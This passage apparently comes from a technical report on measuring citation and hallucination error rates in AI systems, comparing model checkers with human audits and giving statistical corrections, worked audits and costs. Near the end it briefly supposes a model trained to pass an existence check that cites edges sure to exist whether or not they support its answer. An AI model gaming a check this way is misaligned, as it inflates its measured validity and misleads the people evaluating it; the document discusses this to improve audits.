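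Results from their strictest checker, a small classifier, also show that error rates measured on one set of claims may not apply to another. On a labelled set of scientific claims, it flagged 75% of the supported claims and 97% of the unsupported ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 75% of the systems' citations, however many were unsupported. It actually flagged at most 18%, so its error rates on the systems' answers must have been very different.

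### Checkers from 2026

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones are better at many tasks. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test for structured data. Nine models turned triples into sentences in four languages, and other models, the checkers, scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the triples. The researchers scored 648 of the texts themselves, without seeing the checkers' scores or which model had written each text. They used 540 of these to improve the checkers' instructions and kept 108 for a final test.

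| Checker | Same score as people, 540 texts | Same score as people, 108 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 54.8% | 48.1% |

Some of the triples were true and others had false values, such as a 1620 battle dated to 2013. A model that "corrected" the date to 1620 was unfaithful to its source, even though the new date was right. Kochelka and colleagues wanted to know whether models make more such mistakes when the triples are false. When Kimi scored the texts, those from false triples were just 0.05 points lower than those from true ones. When DeepSeek scored the same texts, the gap was 0.18, which might have led to a different conclusion.

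Even the small gap in Kimi's scores may come from the checker. Kimi gave higher scores than people did, by 0.35 points for texts from true triples and 0.16 for texts from false ones. The 0.19-point difference is about four times the gap Kimi was supposed to measure, which suggests that a model checker may be more lenient when the facts are true in the world.

Kimi also sorted the mistakes by type, including errors in meaning that would be hard to find in ordinary prose with a look-up check. It flagged reversed relations in less than 1% of the texts from the largest models and about 3% of those from the smallest. It flagged wrong relations between the right things in about 1% of texts from the largest models and 4% to 6% of those from the smallest.

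Other tests from 2026 confirm that recent checkers still disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight models judged whether web sources supported the claims that cited them. Pairs of models agreed on 77% to 94% of the judgements. The benchmark also included 378 cases on which six models had disagreed and a person had decided. On factual support, individual models matched the person's decision only 43% to 67% of the time. In the TREC test with the strict rule about cited documents, GPT-5 Mini supplied 7,961 labels that the human assessors had not. On 1,000 sentences that people had also judged, its precision and recall were both about 81%, which the organizers describe as similar to their own agreement with the assessors.

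A checker's strictness can still greatly change the measured error rate. *SpatialChain* (2026) tested whether models that answered questions about pictures correctly had also reasoned correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the reasoning faulty in 22% of one model's correct answers, and GPT-5.6 in 47%. The two checkers ranked the nine models similarly, but Claude placed GPT-5.4 third, while GPT-5.6, which is from the same developer as GPT-5.4, placed it first.

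Agreement between two checkers can also depend on which system wrote the answers. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used two models to judge whether quotations supported medical claims. In one test, kappa between them was 0.85 for answers from Claude Sonnet 5 but 0.62 for answers from GPT-5.4. A checker tested on one system's answers may therefore be less reliable on another's.

Agreement is much higher on easier tasks. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people on 90% to 93% of answers to factual-recall questions. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), three recent models gave the same verdict on almost 98% of trivia answers. High agreement on these tasks does not show that the same models can judge whether a source supports a sentence.

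Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, repeated the comparison with NIST's judges, this time using GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. As in 2024, the model and the judges ranked whole systems similarly but differed more on individual topics. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### One system, a model checker and three raters

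Ali, Malik and colleagues (2026) used both a model checker and human raters to evaluate GraphLoom, a system that answers questions about pictures, texts and tables. It turns this material into a graph and gives a language model the most relevant triples. A small classifier then checks the draft answer, and the language model rewrites any unsupported parts.

For the final evaluation, Ali and colleagues switched to a different classifier, MiniCheck. This was a sensible choice, because a system that has already used a checker to revise its answers will tend to do well when the same checker grades them. MiniCheck examined 1,500 examples. Three researchers also rated 300 outputs and settled each verdict by majority vote. Here are the results for GraphLoom, a version that received the same evidence as plain text (Flat-RAG), and two models without retrieval:

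| System | Unsupported claims, MiniCheck | Outputs without hallucination, people |
|---|---|---|
| GraphLoom | 10.5% | 68.5% |
| Flat-RAG | 14.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 17.6% | 56.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.2% | 39.5% |

People found a hallucination in 31.5% of GraphLoom's outputs, while MiniCheck marked 10.5% of GraphLoom's claims as unsupported. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that MiniCheck missed most of the problems, because it is a share of claims rather than whole outputs. If 10.5% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, 68.5% of outputs will be free of errors when each output has about 3.4 claims (ln 0.685 / ln 0.895). The same calculation gives between 3.0 and 3.4 claims for all eight systems in the comparison. The two measures are therefore compatible if outputs have about three claims each, but Ali and colleagues do not report the number. One of the three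 question sets is multiple-choice, and they do not explain which text they split into claims for that set.

Both measures put the eight systems in the same order, which is good evidence that GraphLoom hallucinates less than the others. They do not confirm each other's rates, because MiniCheck and the raters also used different evidence. MiniCheck's input consisted of triples, retrieved facts and another model's description of the picture, while the raters could look at the picture itself. If the description had called an elephant a deer, MiniCheck would have treated "deer" as correct. Ali and colleagues do not report how often the raters agreed with one another.

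MiniCheck's rate could be wrong by more than the 4.3 points that separate GraphLoom from Flat-RAG. In Godbole and Jia's tests, a larger MiniCheck model misestimated error rates by 15.4 points on average for texts written from business data. To measure MiniCheck's accuracy here, the raters could label every claim in their 300 outputs using the evidence that MiniCheck received. Comparing their labels with MiniCheck's would show how many claims it flagged wrongly and how many faults it missed.

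Most of GraphLoom's remaining hallucinations are relations with no supporting edge in the retrieved graph, or plausible descriptions attached to the wrong thing. If the system had to cite an edge for each relation, a look-up check could find many of these errors before the answer went to MiniCheck.

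## When can an automatic check replace a human audit?

An automatic check can replace some of the human judgements in an audit, depending on whether a fixed rule can settle them and whether the source structure is complete.

| Property | Automatic check | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| The item exists (closed source, fixed identifiers) | look-up check | test the extraction step |
| The relation, direction and attributes are right | look-up check | list the wordings that count as equivalent |
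| The item exists (open source) | look-up check | re-check a sample of the flags |
| The valid items support the statement | model checker | label a sample for each system and subject |
| The answer cites everything it needs | look-up check against a list | write the list |

When the source is closed, almost all the risk comes from the steps before the look-up. Gaps in coverage can cause most of the flags when the source is open, as they did with Ovcharov's sparse graph. No exact rule exists for judging support, so people have to measure how often the checker is wrong.

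### Testing the extraction step

To test a look-up check, a person reads a random sample of answers, lists the claimed items and judges each one without seeing the program's results. Even if the program gets all 300 items in a sample right, its error rate might still be above zero. If the rate is e and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 items is (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when e is about 1%. The error rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. For n items without errors, the limit is roughly 3/n, or 3% for 100 items and 0.3% for 1,000.

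The limit is too low if the items come from a small number of answers. With a design effect of 2.8, as in the earlier example of correlated items, 300 items carry about as much information as 107 independent ones, and the limit rises to 2.8%.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate of missed faults. If only 15 of the 300 items were invalid and the program caught all 15, it could still be missing up to 18% of faults. Collecting hundreds of natural faults takes a long time when they are rare, so testers can plant faults by reversing edges or swapping names. If the program catches all 300 of 300 planted faults, it probably misses fewer than 1% of faults of those types, but this test doesn't measure how often it misses other types.

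### Could a program have done the 2024 audit?

The scene graphs in the 2024 audit were closed sources with numbered nodes, so a program could have produced all of the audit's published rates. It could have looked up whether each node or edge existed, then counted the valid items to check whether the whole answer was valid. The form of the answers was the obstacle, because the baseline printed edges without relations and G-Retriever mixed its evidence with explanation.

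A program would have needed three fields: the answer, a list of nodes with their numbers and names, and a list of edges with a start node, a relation and an end node. For the elephant question, a model would return "elephant", the nodes (0, elephant) and (1, bushes), and the edge (0, in, 1). Asking for both number and name lets the program detect when they don't match. The program would also have needed a rule for possible mismatches like G-Retriever's "Node 1".

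Scoring by node number would have been unfair to the baseline, however, because it was never given the numbers in writing and would probably have failed on most items. A fair program would match both systems' answers by name, using a list of synonyms and the earlier rule for nodes that share a name. It would also separately count answers that broke the format, which might have been common with a small model like Llama 2.

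With such a format, He and colleagues could have checked thousands of answers. With 5,000 answers, the 95% interval for G-Retriever's fully valid rate of 62% would be about 61% to 63%, compared with 52% to 71% for 100 answers. The program could not have determined whether the cited edges supported the answers, but the audit's rates did not measure that either.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The share of items that a model checker flags is not the error rate, because the checker misses some faults and flags some correct items. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening, adjusts for both mistakes. If r is the true share of wrong items, s the share of wrong items that the checker flags, and f the share of correct items that it flags, then the total share flagged is

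F = s × r + f × (1 − r),

and solving for r gives

r = (F − f) / (s − f).

The language model that Bąba and Chudziak tested on argument graphs caught about 98% of faults and flagged 9.8% of correct graphs. If it flagged 15% of a new batch, the fault rate, corrected for the model's errors, would be (0.15 − 0.098) / (0.98 − 0.098), or about 6%.

The 6% is very uncertain, because the 9.8% comes from only 112 correct graphs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

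[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of items the checker examined, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and wrong items used to measure its error rates. For a batch of 1,000 graphs, this gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 12%. Running the checker on a million more would barely help. To bring the margin down to two percentage points, people would have to label almost 1,000 correct graphs.

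Someone with that many new labels might do better to estimate the error rate directly from them. Lee and colleagues compare the correction with a plain human audit that uses the same number of labels. By their formula, the corrected rate in this example would have about twice the variance of the audit's rate, even with unlimited automatic checks. If a checker is equally accurate on correct and wrong items, but is right less than 85% of the time, the correction is less precise than the audit at every error rate. When only 6% of items are wrong, the checker has to be right about 95% of the time for the correction to be more precise. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models on users' preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set.

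The formula also fails when a checker flags very little. If the flagged share is below f, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, sets negative results to zero. If a checker flags nothing, the correction gives no useful estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch with no flags from a checker that caught only about a fifth of known problem patterns. A flag rate near zero from such a checker could mean few faults or many.

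#### Reusing old error rates

The correction is most attractive when existing measurements of s and f can be reused. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new batch has a very different share of wrong items, as long as the checker treats correct and wrong items as it did before. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* relies on this assumption when it applies rates from 164 labelled pairs of comments to 65,704 pairs.

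The assumption can fail when the checker is used on a new system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to mark answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but Mistral's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

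Mistral was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The difference s − f, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this difference, so when it is small, a slight mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the result. Fiedler recommends measuring the difference for each system before applying the same error rates to all of them, but this can miss a mismatch that matters. In mathematics, Mistral's values for the two models were statistically compatible and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen.

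Godbole and Jia found the same weakness in a test closer to audits of structured data. They measured a checker's error rates on one system and used those rates to correct the estimates for five others. The correction made the estimates worse on three of four sets of texts. For texts written from business data, the average error rose from 15.4 to 26.9 percentage points. The average error was 52.8 points when the rates came from the system with the fewest mistakes, because that system made too few wrong claims to measure how many the checker caught.

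### Combining a few labels with many flags

Prediction-powered inference starts from a human audit and uses the checker to make it more precise. People label a random sample, and the checker examines both the sample and all the remaining items. The estimate is

H + λ × (F_rest − F_sample),

where H is the share of the sample that people found wrong, F_sample and F_rest are the shares that the checker flagged in the sample and in the rest, and λ is a weight.

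Suppose people read 200 items and find 14 wrong, or 7%. The checker flags 34 of the same items (17%) and 15% of another 10,000. The sample seems to contain slightly more errors than the larger set, so the estimate should move down. With a weight of λ = 0.4 on the difference between the checker's two rates, the estimate is 7 + 0.4 × (15 − 17), or 6.2%.

The best weight depends on how closely the flags follow the human labels:

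λ = Cov(label, flag) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(flag)],

where L is the number of labelled items and U the number of unlabelled ones. If the checker flagged all 14 wrong items and 20 correct ones, the formula gives the 0.4 used here. For a useless checker the best weight is zero, and the estimate is simply the human one.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when unlabelled items greatly outnumber labelled ones, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and automatic scores. They study comparisons between translation systems, but the same rule applies to a single error rate. In the example with 200 labels, the squared correlation is about 0.37, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 310 labels alone. The saving is useful, but the checker is far from replacing human labels, even though it caught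 every fault in the sample.

Divekar (2026) reports a gain of similar size in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*. Adding judgements from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human annotations of search results reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Reaching 3.50 with human annotations alone would have taken about 48 of them.

The method doesn't need an accurate checker, but the labelled sample must come from the same population as the other items. If the labels come from an old system and the audit is of a new one, H is the old system's error rate, and the adjustment only partly corrects it. Each new system or subject area therefore needs its own labels. The sample also can't be tiny. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) reports that with very few labels, the method sometimes does worse than the labels alone.

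In Fiedler's biology test, a version of this method with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which is below the 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7. Fiedler advises making weaker claims when a checker is this poor, whichever method produced the estimate.

### Can a model stand in for an auditor?

Researchers who want labels for individual items, rather than an overall rate, need to know whether a model is as good as another human auditor. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that requires at least three people to label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.

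The researchers leave out one auditor, say A, and compare A and the model with the remaining auditors, B and C. On each item, whichever agrees with more of B and C wins, and ties count for both. Suppose that on 100 items A and the model tie on 90, the model wins six and A wins four. The model is then at least as good as A on 96% of items, and A is at least as good as the model on 94%.

A model costs less than a person, so the test allows it to be slightly worse. The allowance, ε, is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. For each auditor, the researchers calculate

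t = (d̄ − ε) / (s_d / √n),

where d̄ is the auditor's percentage minus the model's (here −0.02), s_d is the standard deviation of the differences on single items, and n is the number of items. A sufficiently negative t means that the model beats this auditor, given the allowance. After a correction for testing several auditors, the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

This test has a serious weakness for audits of cited items, because a checker can pass it without finding any of the invalid ones. Suppose three perfect auditors agree that five of 100 items are invalid, and a checker marks all 100 valid. The checker ties with each auditor on 95 items and loses on five, so d̄ is only 0.05. The checker therefore passes with any of the three recommended allowances.

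Calderon and colleagues saw something similar in ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only model that passed, the small Mistral-7B, also gave mostly top scores. They suggest weighting the items to compensate for rare labels.

A newer version of the test uses a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, take three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the model's, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha before and after. They repeat this on resampled items. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

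α_mixed + 0.1 × (1 − α_human) > α_human.

If the human alpha is 0.80, the allowance is 0.02, so the mixed panel has to stay above 0.78. The checker that accepts everything would fail, because the allowance is zero when the auditors are perfect. The same people don't have to label every item, so the method also suits audits that divide up the work.

Omar and colleagues tested 201 combinations of model and data set, including recent Gemini and GPT models. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough. Results depended strongly on the task. All the models passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none did on four other sets. On one of those four, the human alpha was 0.90, and the best model lowered it to 0.61.

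A pass means little if the human auditors hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Neither test can detect a mistake that the auditors and the model share.

A pass also applies only to the property and domain tested. In Calderon and colleagues' tests on pictures of skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape. Someone who uses a model to judge both edge direction and support should test it on each separately, and again in each new subject area.

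### A worked audit of 1,000 items

Flags also help auditors decide what to read. Suppose a program checks 1,000 claimed items, flags 100 and passes 900. The auditors read all 100 flagged items and find 60 wrong. They then read a random 150 of the passed items and find three wrong (2%).

| | Items | Read by people | Found wrong | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
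| Passed | 900 | 150 | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 63 | 78 |

The estimated error rate is 7.8%, compared with 10% if every flag is counted as an error. If the auditors had read only the flagged items, they would have reported 6% and missed the unflagged faults.

All the sampling uncertainty comes from the 750 passed items that nobody read. The auditors found three errors in the 150 passed items they did read, which gives a 95% interval of 0.7% to 5.7%, so between 6 and 51 of the 900 passed items may be wrong. The interval for the total error rate runs from about 6.6% to 11%, which includes the 10% estimate from the flags. Reading more passed items would narrow this interval. If the auditors read 300 passed items and found no errors, the error rate among passed items would probably be below 1%, or at most about nine of the 900.

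Splitting the work this way gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 250 items drawn at random from all 1,000. Without the flags, the auditors would have to read about 450 items to get the same precision. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines the same idea with prediction-powered inference and shows that dividing the items into groups can considerably improve its estimates.

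The audit also measures how well the program detects faults. The program caught about 60 of 78 faults (77%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 922 correct items (4%). These rates may not hold for the next system, so using them there in the Rogan-Gladen formula may give a wrong estimate. The plan itself can safely be reused because the auditors read a new sample each time.

The 7.8% also depends on the readers making no mistakes. If they overlook some wrong items, as human auditors often do, the true rate is higher. Having a second reader check part of the sample would show how often this happens.

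### What the checks cost

Few sources report costs, and those that do measured different tasks, so the figures are useful only for rough comparison:

| Check | Time per unit |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules on an argument graph (Bąba and Chudziak) | about 1 millisecond |
| Fixed rules on a text about a graph (Peng and colleagues) | under 5 milliseconds |
| Language model on an argument graph (Bąba and Chudziak) | about 2.8 seconds |
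| Expert label on a search result (Divekar) | about 72 seconds |
| Full error annotation of a basketball report (Thomson and Reiter) | 20 to 30 minutes per person |

Divekar's figure assumes that two hours of expert work covered all 100 labels in a test on a working search system. At these speeds, checking 1,000 items would take fixed rules a few seconds, a language model 46 minutes if it handled them one at a time, and an expert 20 hours. The 250 items in the worked audit would take an expert five hours.

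Besides the time spent on checking, Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, count the work of making an output checkable and of finding out whether to trust the check. For a look-up check, this includes designing the answer format and writing the lists of equivalent names, then labelling the test sample to find out whether the check is reliable. An automatic check may therefore take more work than a human audit if it is used once on 100 answers, but much less if the developers run it on every new version of a system.

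### Why people should still read some answers

Replacing human audits is easiest to justify for repetitive look-ups. People are slow, overlook errors, and can check only small samples. An error that affects one answer in 200 has a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 100, while a program can check every answer. Calderon and colleagues say that models also avoid fatigue and misread guidelines, though they did not measure either.

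But a program finds only the faults its rules cover. A person who knows the subject may notice others, such as the invented argument schemes that passed Bąba and Chudziak's validator.

Automatic checks can also lose their value once developers optimize for them. Qian and Ge point out that the system under review produces the citations and records that the checker examines. A model trained to pass an existence check might learn to cite edges that certainly exist, whether or not they support its answer. Its validity rate would then rise while its evidence got worse. A person who read the whole answer would have a good chance of noticing the weaker evidence.

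A small audit can find new kinds of error. By the same calculation as the zero-errors rule, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a given fault that affects 1% of answers. The readers need to see complete answers, including those that passed every check, and they need room to report problems that aren't on the form. At 72 seconds per answer, this would take six hours, or more if the answers are long. Developers should repeat the audit whenever they change the model, the prompt, the answer format or the source structure, since any of these changes can introduce faults that the existing rules don't cover.
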